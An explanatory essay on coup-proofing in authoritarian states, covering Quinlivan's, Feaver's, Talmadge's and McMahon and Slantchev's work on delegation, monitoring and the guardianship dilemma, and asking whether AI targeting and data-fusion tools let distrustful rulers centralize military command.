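# Coup-proofing and AI: why rulers who fear their officers want centralized military command

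## Coups, coup-proofing and the case for central control

A coup d'état is a seizure of state power by a small group inside the state, usually one that includes soldiers. Coup-proofing is political scientists' term for the measures a regime takes to prevent a military coup, such as raising a presidential guard that can block the regular army or setting several secret services to watch the officers. Many rulers who fear their officers also keep military command in their own hands, so that units move and fire only on orders from the top. These measures are meant to protect the ruler, but they usually make the army fight worse than it could. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question of how much they must weaken the army, because software can now combine sensor reports, propose targets and guide some weapons, tasks that even a distrustful ruler once had to leave to officers.

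Rulers have reason to fear their officers. Since 2020 soldiers have seized power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon, and twice in Burkina Faso, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Military rulers are at risk too. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought for several hours in Niamey, the capital of Niger, against forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, whose junta took power in 2023. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls the fighting an apparent attempt to seize power and the regime's most significant challenge so far.

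### What counts as a coup

The best-known definition of a coup comes from Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968), a book written as a manual for plotters. It describes a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to end the government's control over the rest. This definition rests on a picture of the state as a machine. Armies, police forces and ministries divide their work among departments with fixed procedures, and the people in them carry out an order if it comes from the right source at the right level. Plotters therefore don't have to defeat the army if they control the few posts whose orders the others will follow.

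This also explains why some states are easier targets. In a very small bureaucracy, everyone works too close to the leadership for a plot to develop. In the most advanced countries, officials judge for themselves which orders are proper, which makes a coup very difficult. Most states, in Luttwak's view, lie between these extremes, with a bureaucracy large enough to infiltrate and obedient enough to be worth seizing.

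A revolution begins with uncoordinated crowds and aims to change the social and political order as well as the leaders. A coup does not use crowds or large-scale combat, and it is not tied to any particular politics. Assassination is narrower than a coup, since killing a leader does not by itself put the killer in power. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) count a killing in their dataset only if it was part of a wider conspiracy within the state to take over the government. This rule includes the murder of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 but excludes that of President Habyarimana of Rwanda in 1994.

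Mutiny is harder to separate from a coup, because it also involves soldiers disobeying together. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2022), in *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018*, reserve the word for revolts by serving troops whose main goal is something other than political power. Pay is a common goal. The 2017 mutinies in Côte d'Ivoire ended only when the government promised about 8,500 soldiers the equivalent of $19,000 each. But goals can change within a day. In Mali in 2012, a small mutiny at the Kati barracks turned into a coup when Captain Amadou Sanogo and supporters went to the capital and removed the government. Few of the 159 African mutinies that Schiel and colleagues recorded escalated this way, though a mutiny was associated with a higher likelihood of a later coup.

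Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and they call it successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They count 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Attempts have become rarer since the mid-1960s, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 onward succeeded. The count excludes self-coups, in which a sitting leader takes unlawful powers. It also excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. Excluding plots makes coup-proofing hard to assess, because if a measure stops real conspirators before they act, there is no attempt to count.

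### The elements of coup-proofing

Much of the early research on coup-proofing drew on the Arab states after the Second World War. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) counts 55 coup attempts there between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power in Syria and Saddam Hussein in Iraq, and both were still ruling when Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, set out to explain how they and the Saudi royal family had stayed in power.

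Quinlivan defines coup-proofing as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup" and finds five elements common to the three countries:

1. The ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup with people bound to the regime by family, ethnic or religious loyalty.
2. The regime builds an armed force parallel to the regular military.
3. Several security agencies with overlapping duties watch the military and one another, each with its own line to the leadership.
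4. The regime encourages technical expertness in the regular military.
5. The regime finds the money to pay for all of this.

Rulers who rely on special loyalties soon run short of people. The Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asads belong, made up about 12 percent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 men for every 1,000 inhabitants, while controlling a country in open internal conflict may take as many as 20. An army is even harder to fill. A community must number more than 70,000 to provide 10,000 soldiers of that age, roughly the lower ranks of one division, even if every eligible man serves. A trusted circle can staff a guard and a secret police, but a large field army has to draw on nearly everybody else. A machine that reduced the number of outsiders a ruler needed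 in war would be valuable for that reason alone.

A parallel force can stop a coup by preventing a quick seizure of the capital. Syria's Defense Companies, under Asad's brother Rifaat, began as such a force. They also illustrate the guardianship dilemma: troops strong enough to protect a ruler are strong enough to remove him. When Asad fell ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that Rifaat wanted the presidency, Rifaat had four brigades, the largest group of forces in Damascus. Asad brought in the Special Forces and parts of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard. After a standoff lasting weeks, the brothers met face to face and Rifaat backed down.

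In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, then the Iraqi regime's only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organization and little political support. The attempt taught the regime why it needed several security agencies. Luttwak observes that informers inside a conspiracy are in the best position to join it. If several services spy separately, an informer tempted to join must consider that another plotter may be working for a rival service.

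Quinlivan argues that a ruler who fears a coup may still want skilled officers, because skill makes them cautious. An officer who can estimate the strength needed to beat the parallel force will conclude that the plot requires more units. Adding units means more conspirators and more messages among them, which makes discovery more likely.

Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, defines coup-proofing more narrowly, as measures that reduce the military's ability to carry out a coup. This excludes generous budgets and privileges, which reduce officers' willingness to attempt one but leave the army better equipped if the officers later become dissatisfied.

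### Centralized command and the AI systems that might serve it

Centralized command is not on Quinlivan's list, but research on how armies organize themselves covers it. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) examines command arrangements alongside promotion, training and the management of information, and *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) explains how all four vary with the internal and external threats a regime faces. Under centralized command, those at or near the top make the decisions on moving and firing, rather than giving a subordinate a goal and leaving the method to that officer. This appeals to a ruler worried about coups because plotters have to bring troops to the capital, and if every movement needs permission, an unexplained column on the road is already a warning.

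Rulers can centralize control while keeping the armed forces divided. Luttwak notes that where separate forces serve to prevent a coup, they have no joint operational headquarters, and the regime discourages or even forbids communication among them. The forces are then connected only through the ruler. Asad ran Syria largely by making telephone calls, and perhaps three or four security chiefs had the right to call him back. Iraq's army chief of staff at the time later reported that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

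Three kinds of military technology are relevant to such an arrangement. Data fusion combines sensor feeds and reports into one picture of the battlefield. For example, software might put drone video, radar tracks and messages from units on a single map and work out which of them refer to the same vehicle. A decision-support system analyses a situation and proposes options, such as a ranked list of targets, to a human commander, who makes the choice. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A drone whose remote pilot chooses each target is not autonomous in this sense, however much software it carries.

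During the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, within the Maven Smart System, a military platform from the software firm Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry 2026) reports that the command used it to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The operational tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The United States did not adopt the system out of fear of its generals, so the example shows how much work such software can handle, but not what a ruler with that fear would do with it.

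### The argument for AI-assisted central control

The substitution thesis is the claim that a leader who distrusts officers will use AI to make up for them. In full, the argument runs:

1. A ruler who fears a coup is safer holding command centrally.
2. Central control has fought badly because the centre lacked information, lacked the attention to act on what it had, and still needed officers to carry out its orders.
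3. AI relieves these limits: data fusion supplies the information, decision-support systems stretch the attention, and autonomous weapons reduce the need for officers.
4. Such rulers will therefore centralize further, and with better results than before.

**Safety at the centre.** Coups that succeeded because control was unified would count against premise 1. Luttwak gives a South Korean example in the preface to the 2016 edition. In October 1977, after American pressure for better coordination against North Korean raids, South Korea merged the security organizations of its army, navy and air force into one Defense Security Command. Two years later, after President Park Chung Hee was assassinated, the command's head, a two-star general named Chun Doo Hwan, used it to bring down the army's chief of staff and take the presidency. Luttwak is certain that three competing organizations would have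 prevented this. But a general ran the command and the president was already dead, so a closer test would be a coup against a living ruler who personally held the controls.

The premise would also be weaker if data showed that regimes with centralized command suffered as many coups as similar regimes without it. Similar regimes are hard to find because the rulers in most danger have the strongest reason to centralize. Research on counterbalancing, or keeping separate armed forces that can block one another, has produced mixed results. Sudduth cites a 2012 analysis by Powell in which larger paramilitary forces, relative to the army, were associated with fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, while the number of separate military organizations had no effect.

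**The causes of poor performance.** Premise 2 combines a fact with an explanation, and either could be wrong. Examples of tightly centralized armies beating comparable opponents would count against the factual claim. The explanation would be weaker if the damage came mainly from other parts of coup-proofing. Sudduth's survey of the research lists several possible causes: promotion for loyalty, frequent rotation that keeps commanders from forming ties with their troops, bans on joint training, and money diverted to paramilitary forces. A ruler with perfect information would still have all of these problems. Quinlivan's account gives the premise some initial plausibility. Operations that combined regular and parallel forces had a chance when they were carefully planned, had trusted commanders and moved no faster than information could flow between the forces. Their prospects were poor when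 the pace made it hard for information to keep up.

**What AI can relieve.** The best evidence on premise 3 would come from how the systems work in practice. Data fusion would not help the ruler if frightened officers supplied false reports and no sensor could correct them. Decision support would fail if the centre approved proposals it had no time to examine. Kane and Chaudhry warn of excessive deference to articulate recommendations that come with precise coordinates, a form of automation bias. Autonomous weapons might only replace the need for officers with a need for technicians, programmers and maintenance crews, whom the ruler would also have to trust.

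**What rulers will do.** Premise 4 predicts both a choice and its outcome. Rulers who have the technology might not use it to centralize command, perhaps because they distrust its builders as much as their generals, or because they have other means of defence. Sudduth describes research by Brown and colleagues, using global data from 1970 to 2001, on "strategic substitutes" such as weapons of mass destruction and alliances, which let leaders offset a weakened army without relaxing their coup-proofing. That is a precedent for using AI as another substitute, but a ruler with a nuclear arsenal or a strong ally may also need it less. The prediction about the outcome would be wrong if regimes centralized with AI and their armies fought no better, or if plotters found the new controls as useful as the ruler did.

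## Delegation, monitoring and the risk of arming one's guards

No ruler can lead every company and read every radar screen, so even a tightly centralized army depends on people who follow orders out of the ruler's sight. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose conduct the principal can only partly see. Monitoring is whatever the principal does to learn how the agent behaves. If AI makes monitoring easier, a distrustful ruler could control officers more tightly or delegate more to them, and there are theoretical reasons to expect either.

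### Working, shirking and the expectation of punishment

Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied this idea to soldiers in *Armed Servants* (2003). The dominant theory until then came from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which held that officers obey civilians because they are professionals, and that civilians in return leave military matters to them. Feaver treats obedience as a decision. Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and officers then choose whether to obey based on how far their wishes differ from the civilians', how likely they think they are to be caught disobeying, and whether they expect to be punished if they are.

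In Feaver's terms, officers "work" when they diligently try to do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they do anything else. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's book that the South African organization ACCORD published, points out that an army energetically pursuing its own policy is still shirking. A general who dislikes a planned operation also shirks if he exaggerates the number of troops it needs, much as a mechanic may recommend unnecessary repairs. Civilians want both protection from enemies and control over decisions, so an officer who wins a battle by ignoring instructions protects them but undermines their control.

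Civilians can monitor the military more or less intrusively. At the mild end, they screen candidates for senior posts or rely on "fire alarms", third parties such as journalists, think tanks and rival services that watch the military for their own reasons. "Police patrols" are more intrusive because the civilians themselves order audits, inspections and regular reports. The most intrusive step is to take back delegated authority, either temporarily, for instance by planning an operation in the ministry instead of at military headquarters, or permanently, by centralizing command.

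Officers value autonomy, so civilians can also offer to watch them less closely as a reward for good conduct. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarizes the theory's prediction that the more expensive monitoring is, the less intrusive it is likely to be.

Most principal-agent models assume that a principal who discovers shirking will punish it. Feaver drops this assumption because soldiers have weapons and often public prestige. Civilians can cut budgets, force officers into retirement or bring them before a military court. Some have gone outside the law, most notoriously Stalin, whose regime shot thousands of officers in the 1930s on suspicion of disloyalty. But even a secure government may hold back. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examine two American cases in which they see little doubt that a general was insubordinate: Douglas MacArthur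 during the Korean War, and Colin Powell when he helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let homosexuals serve openly. President Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell served out his term as the country's most senior officer.

Feaver also applies the theory to the friction between American civilians and officers in the 1990s. Monitoring had become easier, but officers expected less punishment and disagreed more with what civilians asked of them. The theory predicts that under these conditions civilians will monitor intrusively and officers will still shirk. Easier monitoring led civilians to watch more closely, but it did not by itself make officers obey.

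### What changes in a dictatorship

Feaver built the theory for countries where the military accepts that civilians may punish it. Without that acceptance, the relationship rests entirely on force. Feaver calls a coup "the ultimate in shirking" because it turns the old agent into the new principal. Plotters who succeed take over the courts and prisons that the ruler would have used to punish them, so the ruler can punish only those who fail or whom the security services catch in time.

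A ruler who catches disloyal officers still needs someone to arrest them, and many coups have begun when a government tried to punish its soldiers. Asad could face down his brother Rifaat only after bringing in other troops.

Feaver thought the theory would need significant changes to fit states where coups are common. *Agency Theory* is more optimistic. It argues that wherever a civilian government has real power, the government and the military still choose their actions in response to each other, and that foreign organizations can impose some of the punishment the government can't. Southern African states sent troops into Lesotho in 1998 in response to a suspected coup. The African Union acted against Mauritania after the 2005 coup, but the coup stood. Outside punishment may make power less rewarding for a successful plotter, but a ruler can't count on it to reverse a coup.

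### A plotter's calculation

A simple example shows how detection and punishment work together. Suppose a coup succeeds half the time. Success is worth 200 to the plotter, failure or discovery before the attempt is worth -100, and staying loyal is worth 0. If the ruler cannot detect plots early, the plotter's expected gain is half of 200 minus half of 100, which is 50. An officer who cares only about the average result will attempt the coup.

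Now let *d* be the probability that the ruler discovers the plot in time. The expected gain becomes:

(1 − *d*) × 50 − *d* × 100 = 50 − 150*d*

This falls to zero when *d* is one third. The ruler doesn't have to catch most plots, because early discovery replaces a gamble worth 50 with a certain loss of 100. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a good deal:

| Change to the example | Early detection needed to deter the plotter |
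|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| Early discovery brings exile, a loss of only 50 | 50% |
| Foreign sanctions reduce the value of success to 140 | 17% |
| A stronger force raises the chance of success to 70% | 52% |
| The regime mistakenly punishes one loyal officer in five | 47% |

Punishing officers by mistake makes loyalty less attractive. If a loyal officer has a one-in-five chance of being wrongly punished and losing 100, staying loyal is worth −20 on average, and the ruler has to make plotting worth less than that. Surveillance that catches more plotters but also accuses more innocent officers may therefore deter plotting no better.

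Suppose a ruler would lose 120 in a successful coup, and an undeterred plot has an even chance of success, so the expected loss is 60. Deterring the officer takes 34 percentage points of detection. If each point costs 3, deterrence costs 102, and the ruler does better to run the risk or keep the officer weak. If each point costs 1, deterrence costs only 34 and is worthwhile. Buying just 30 points would be a waste, because the officer would still plot and the ruler would have spent 30 to reduce the expected loss by 18. Monitoring may therefore become somewhat cheaper without any effect on the ruler's policy, until a slight further fall in price changes it entirely.

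At the lower price, the ruler could also spend 53 on enough detection to deter an officer whose stronger force would win 70 percent of the time. This costs 19 more than deterring the weaker officer, and it makes sense if the added strength is worth at least that much against foreign enemies.

These calculations assume a single plotter who knows the odds. In practice, officers act on what they believe the detection rate to be, so surveillance that nobody suspects may catch plotters but won't deter them. Officers who know about the surveillance may plot more carefully, which lowers the actual detection rate.

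### Models of the guardianship dilemma

Arming the officer in the example raised the chance of detection needed from 33 to 52 percent, which illustrates the guardianship dilemma. Coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The usual account of the dilemma implies that rulers with the most dangerous enemies should face the greatest risk of a coup, because they need the strongest armies. Formal models have tested that reasoning by specifying what each side knows and what the ruler can control.

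A ruler can reduce the risk of betrayal by choosing a less competent guard. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) models a ruler whose chief minister, or vizier, may betray the regime to an outside enemy. The main assumption is that a competent vizier is better at judging the enemy's strength, and therefore when to betray the ruler. A less competent vizier is more likely to stay loyal and costs less to keep loyal, so the ruler accepts some incompetence. The ruler still avoids very incompetent viziers, because they would waste resources on enemies who pose little danger.

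McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that competence in this model is unrelated to the ability to defeat the enemy. If an incompetent vizier also loses wars, the ruler gains little by hiring one. The usual version of the dilemma leaves out that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies, and their own model starts from this point.

In the model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to provide. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and the survivor then has to face an external threat. Let *S* be the army's fighting strength, meaning the general's competence multiplied by the resources. The ruler's own guard has a strength of 1 and the external threat a strength of *T*. An army of strength *S* beats an opponent of strength *X* with probability *S*/(*S* + *X*). A loyal general who defeats the threat keeps a privileged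 position worth *b*, while one who seizes power and then defeats the threat gets 1. Defeat at any stage brings 0, and a coup costs the general *c* whatever happens. The general stays loyal if:

*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

When a coup is tempting at all, the right-hand side rises with *S*, so a stronger army needs a more threatening enemy to keep it loyal. This agrees with the traditional dilemma, but a large enough threat will keep any given army loyal.

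McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.30 and threats of 1 and 4. Against the larger threat, the best army for the money has a strength of 4. Its general has an 80 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler but only a 50 percent chance of then surviving the enemy, so a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10 to him. Loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so he stays loyal. If the same army faces a threat of only 1, a coup is worth 0.34 and loyalty 0.20, so the general rebels. A ruler who knows that the threat is small can prevent this by limiting the army's strength to about 2.2, although 3 would be better for defence.

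The model therefore produces no coups as long as the ruler knows the size of the threat, though the army is sometimes weaker than it should be. Coups happen when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler has to guess. A ruler who prepares for a large threat risks a coup if the threat turns out to be small. Preparing for a small threat keeps the ruler safe from the general, but if the threat turns out to be large, the army in the example wins about 35 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

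Some evidence fits the claim that serious threats keep soldiers loyal. McMahon and Slantchev cite research that finds fewer coups during wars and international crises, when a government can hardly overlook the danger. But that research explains the pattern in other ways, for example that soldiers lack the opportunity to plot while the army is fighting. After Mali's 2012 coup, the new rulers still faced a rebellion by Tuareg fighters, which shows that a threat can outlive the government. But the rebellion had not kept the soldiers loyal, so the case fits the claim poorly.

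The model also predicts that a ruler will always choose the ablest general available, preferably from a privileged group, and limit his resources to keep him from becoming a threat, because the ruler has to pay for resources but not for competence. McMahon and Slantchev test this on Saddam Hussein's high command. Of the 27 men who held senior posts in the last two years of the Iran-Iraq War, 19 had kept their posts or been promoted by 1990 or 1991. Two had died, two had retired, and the fate of four is unknown. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76 percent of the survivors. This counts against the idea that he would replace proven commanders with docile ones as soon as the war ended. But the evidence covers only one regime over about two years, and these men had already passed Saddam's loyalty tests to reach the high command.

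Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja reach a different conclusion about competence. In their model the threat comes from the agent, who can overthrow the ruler and will then need an agent too. Rulers in the model generally choose agents of middling ability. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, gives Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov as an example. Able rulers can risk abler deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü. An inept ruler may do best with no regular deputy, like Idi Amin, who often served as his own minister of defence. The abstract in *Models of Autocracy*, a 2026 American Economic Association conference programme, adds that competent agents also have more to gain from seizing power, because they would be better at preventing coups afterwards.

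The disagreement is over whether a ruler can separate ability from the means to use it. A ruler can limit a brilliant general's power by providing fewer tanks, but it is harder to limit a deputy's power when it comes from political skill and connections. McMahon and Slantchev's answer is therefore more convincing for field commanders than for the people closest to the ruler.

Jack Paine, a political scientist at Emory University, has reframed the dilemma by adding another kind of disloyalty, in which the army doesn't stage a coup but stands aside while outsiders bring the regime down. Soldiers who expect to keep their careers under the next government have little reason to fight for the present one. Against opponents who would let soldiers stay on, a ruler may prefer a weaker army whose fate depends on the regime to a capable one that could survive its fall. A growing threat therefore doesn't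 always lead the ruler to choose a more capable army.

Paine has also studied rulers who try to win loyalty by sharing power. In a model listed in the American Economic Association programme, sharing power helps the other side defend what the ruler has promised it, but also makes it better able to attack the ruler. A ruler may therefore prefer to risk a revolt rather than share power. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that some regimes founded by rebels escape this problem. Rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win long wars. After victory, this shared history lets the former comrades believe one another's promises, and the regimes they found tend to last.

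### Tighter control or safer delegation

Under Feaver's theory, easier monitoring makes intrusive control more practical, so a distrustful ruler can take back decisions once left to officers. McMahon and Slantchev's model suggests that better surveillance could instead let the ruler safely provide a stronger army, as would anything else that raises the general's cost of a coup. With their illustrative numbers and a known threat of 1, raising that cost from 0.30 to 0.40 lifts the safe limit on the army's strength from about 2.2 to 3.3. The ruler can then safely have the army of strength 3 that defence requires.

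A ruler has more reason to delegate command when the foreign enemy is strong and well understood. Such an enemy gives the general a reason to stay loyal and makes poor performance in battle more dangerous for the ruler. Against a weak enemy, the ruler can accept a less effective army in return for safety at home. The choice also depends on how much officers at the front know that the ruler doesn't. If software gave the ruler both the information and the attention needed to direct a battle, the ruler would lose less by taking back command.

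Intrusive control is more likely where deterrence fails. In the earlier example, an officer certain to win once the coup begins would still stay loyal if the ruler detected two plots in three. But if the security services catch only one in five, or no reliable unit will make the arrests, the ruler has to stop officers from acting in the first place. Rulers with the most to lose may use intrusive control even where deterrence works. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models dictatorships that decay from within. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises the stakes of losing power, which leads the ruler to value loyalty over competence. Cheaper surveillance that made repression easier could start the same process.

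Delegation depends heavily on accurate monitoring. Officers with discretion will sometimes move troops in unexpected ways, and if the monitoring system flags every surprise as a plot, they will learn to ask permission for everything. Command then becomes centralized even though the ruler meant to delegate.

Officers also need some confidence in the ruler. Sudduth describes Milan Svolik's argument that soldiers who lack precise information about a government's plans may attempt a coup because they mistakenly believe it has broken its promises to them. Surveillance of officers does not correct that mistake, and it may also make autonomy less useful as a reward, because a promise to watch less closely is hard to believe when watching costs almost nothing.

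Tools that inform the ruler about the enemy, rather than about the officers, could encourage either delegation or centralized command. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the dilemma of arming one's guards weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's, because the ruler can then size the army to the threat. Better information about the front would therefore make it safer to arm a general, but it would also help the ruler give orders directly. The ruler's choice would be visible in peacetime, in whether a colonel may move a battalion and have the record checked afterwards or must wait for permission.

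## Central permission to move troops and release ammunition

Saddam Hussein strictly controlled all movements of Iraqi troops and equipment, according to *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak* (2007), which Stephen Hosmer wrote for RAND mainly from interviews with former senior Iraqi officials. A colonel had to wait for permission to move his troops. Other rulers in the region used similar controls. These controls each make some step of a coup harder, but also hinder something an army has to do in battle.

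### What each control blocks

When the capital must approve every troop movement, plotters expose themselves as soon as they set off, but units in battle also have to wait for permission. Suppose an officer sees an enemy column break through and needs three hours to get permission to block it. At 20 kilometres an hour, the column will advance 60 kilometres in that time. AI could most obviously help by shortening this delay. If software cut the wait to ten minutes, the column would advance only about three kilometres, provided the people at the centre believed the officer's report and granted the request.

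When ammunition is stored apart from the troops, a commander plotting a coup also needs the help of whoever controls the depot, because a unit with empty guns can't fight the presidential guard. A coded weapon lock applies the same idea electronically. But in war, a unit caught by surprise has to collect its shells before it can shoot, and crews who rarely handle live ammunition get little practice. Rulers can restrict pilots in a similar way by limiting their fuel. Quinlivan reports that the Saudi air force commonly does this on training flights, which limits how far a disloyal pilot could fly but also how much pilots can practise.

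A ruler can also keep the army far from the capital, so that loyal troops have time to stop plotters on the way. After a defence survey in 1974, Saudi Arabia moved its regular army to new military cities near the borders. The National Guard, a separate force recruited from tribes loyal to the royal family, put garrisons in Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il, between the army and the capital. This arrangement weakened Saudi defences against a foreign enemy relatively little, because the military cities also lay on the likely invasion routes and the frontline units received the country's best equipment.

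Syria gave its best equipment to units around Damascus instead, and this hurt it in the 1973 war with Israel. Syria and Egypt had each just received several hundred Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two armoured divisions in the rear, not to the infantry divisions that opened the assault. Syria had a military reason for this, since it wanted a reserve to exploit a breakthrough. But the T-62s missed the initial attack, which had the advantages of surprise and a detailed plan, and arrived only for the desperate fighting that followed. The Guard fought as a single brigade in a battle between divisions and appears to have lost much of its T-62 force in one attack on the third day. Quinlivan adds that neither the Syrian nor the Saudi reserve had its own headquarters, so their units could only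 reinforce other formations one at a time.

Limits on contact between officers make it harder for the first conspirators in a plot to recruit others. Saddam restricted even social contact between senior officers, according to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), an American military study based on interviews with Iraqi leaders and thousands of captured documents. But officers who aren't allowed to talk to one another also can't arrange for artillery to support a neighbouring unit's attack, or learn that the unit on their flank has retreated. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* lists severe limits on communication between branches of the armed forces among the measures that reduce their fighting ability.

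Parallel reporting lines help the ruler if plotters capture a headquarters. A guard force that takes orders from the palace rather than the defence ministry will not automatically follow a general who has seized the ministry. Reports also travel through separate channels. Iraq's Military Security Service was independent of the other agencies and had about 5,000 people, enough to place agents in every formation and at every level. On the battlefield, however, two forces with different superiors have no common commander who can tell one to hold while the other attacks, and faster messages would not settle which force should obey the other.

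### Talmadge's comparison of four armies

Huntington argued that armies fight best when politicians leave them alone. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, the doctoral thesis behind the later book *The Dictator's Army*, argues that the kind of political intervention matters more than the amount. Argentina's military had great autonomy under the junta and performed badly, while the Israeli army fought well under the close personal control of David Ben-Gurion. Talmadge therefore compares what leaders do in four areas, and describes the best and worst practices in each:

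| Area | Best practices | Worst practices |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | Leaders reward competence and performance in battle | Leaders reward loyalty and select against proven fighters |
| Training | Small and large units train often and realistically | Leaders restrict training |
| Command | Officers in the field make decisions | The leader makes decisions and narrows each officer's authority |
| Information | Officers share information with superiors, subordinates and other units | Leaders restrict communication in every direction |

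Many armies lie between these extremes. The worst command practices combine centralization with fragmentation. The leader makes the decisions, and no subordinate officer has authority over enough of the army to make up for a bad or late decision.

Talmadge separates battlefield effectiveness from victory, because allies, terrain and sheer size can decide a war. An effective army's units hold together under attack, are trained in basic tactics, and have the initiative and coordination for complex operations, such as attacks that combine tanks, infantry and artillery.

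To test the argument, Talmadge compared the opposing states in two wars: North and South Vietnam between 1961 and 1975, and Iran and Iraq between 1980 and 1988. The states in each pair were similar in many of the things that usually explain military performance, including wealth, population, type of regime and what each side stood to lose. All four states were undemocratic, and politicians intervened heavily in all four armies. If regime type or the amount of intervention determined performance, the armies should have fought about equally well.

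North and South Vietnam had populations of the same size and almost identical levels of economic development, and the South also received enormous American aid. South Vietnam's leaders generally followed the worst practices, and its army did badly. North Vietnam's leaders intervened in their army just as much, but in ways that made it fight better.

The most useful comparison is within South Vietnam. Its leaders consistently treated the army's 1st Division better than the rest, with practices that ranged from mixed to best, and Talmadge finds that the division's performance in the war's major battles was almost indistinguishable from that of North Vietnamese units. The division had the same government, ally and national culture as the units that fought badly, so none of these can explain the difference. But leaders had reasons to treat this division differently, because it was based around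 Hue, far north of Saigon, where its troops were less of a danger to the government and a strong enemy was close by. Some of its success may have come from whatever made leaders willing to trust it.

In the Iran-Iraq War, both governments began with the worst practices, and most of the first six years were a bloody stalemate. Iran had more wealth and three times as many people, and Iraq had better weapons and stronger allies, but neither could use these advantages. Iran's regular army showed more tactical skill than the revolutionary volunteers in the opening battles. American instructors had trained these army units in the 1970s under the Shah, who had followed slightly better practices before the revolution overthrew him in 1979. Iran's new leaders mistakenly credited the volunteers with the early successes and never properly integrated the two forces.

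Case studies of this kind can trace how an order or a promotion affected a battle, but four states are too few to separate the effects of the four practices. Rulers who centralize command usually also restrict training and promote for loyalty. Talmadge's evidence therefore supports the claim that the practices are damaging in combination, but it can't show how much of the damage a ruler could avoid by training and promoting officers well while keeping control of every movement.

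### Saddam loosens his grip

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. The Republican Guard was then little more than one oversized brigade, and Saddam held it back because its job was to stop coups. The regular army reached the Iranian city of Khorramshahr within days but could not drive out the infantry defending it. The Guard brigade and a special forces brigade took a hurried course in urban warfare and joined the attack, and Iraq took full control of the city on 24 October. Even as the Guard brigade moved to the front, the regime sent one of its units back to protect Baghdad.

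For several years the regime relied on large numbers of troops. The Popular Army, a lightly trained militia run by the ruling Baath Party, grew to perhaps 650,000 people but often collapsed when Iranians attacked. The Guard had expanded to only about seven brigades by 1986.

On 15 March 1987 Saddam met his commanders and senior officials, reportedly to discuss the risk that a defensive war of attrition would end in defeat. They decided to expand the Guard and other elite units into a force that could take the offensive. The Guard grew to 28 brigades under six commands, each roughly the size of a division. Saddam's relatives and associates from his home town of Tikrit could not fill so many posts, so the regime recruited from other communities, drafted college students and transferred competent officers from the regular army. In the last offensives of the war, the Guard and the regular army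 fought together in corps, formations of several divisions. Iraq retook the Fao Peninsula in April 1988, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire that summer.

Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, uses declassified documents and newer histories to explain the improvement. Saddam came to see the threats to his regime differently and changed policy in all four areas. The same ruler and political system produced a much better army within a few years, which is hard to explain if dictatorship itself ruins armies. But the decisions of March 1987 also included more gas attacks and more attacks on oil tankers, and the Guard received a large share of the country's best soldiers. Looser command may have needed these advantages to succeed.

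The timing fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a serious foreign threat can keep a strong army loyal. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) finds that coup risk declines when a war between states is prolonged. Saddam therefore had more to fear from Iran in 1987 and perhaps less to fear from Iraqi officers. Even so, he kept his protection at home. When Iraq later fought over Kuwait, the Guard's Baghdad Division appears to have stayed in or near the capital throughout the ground war.

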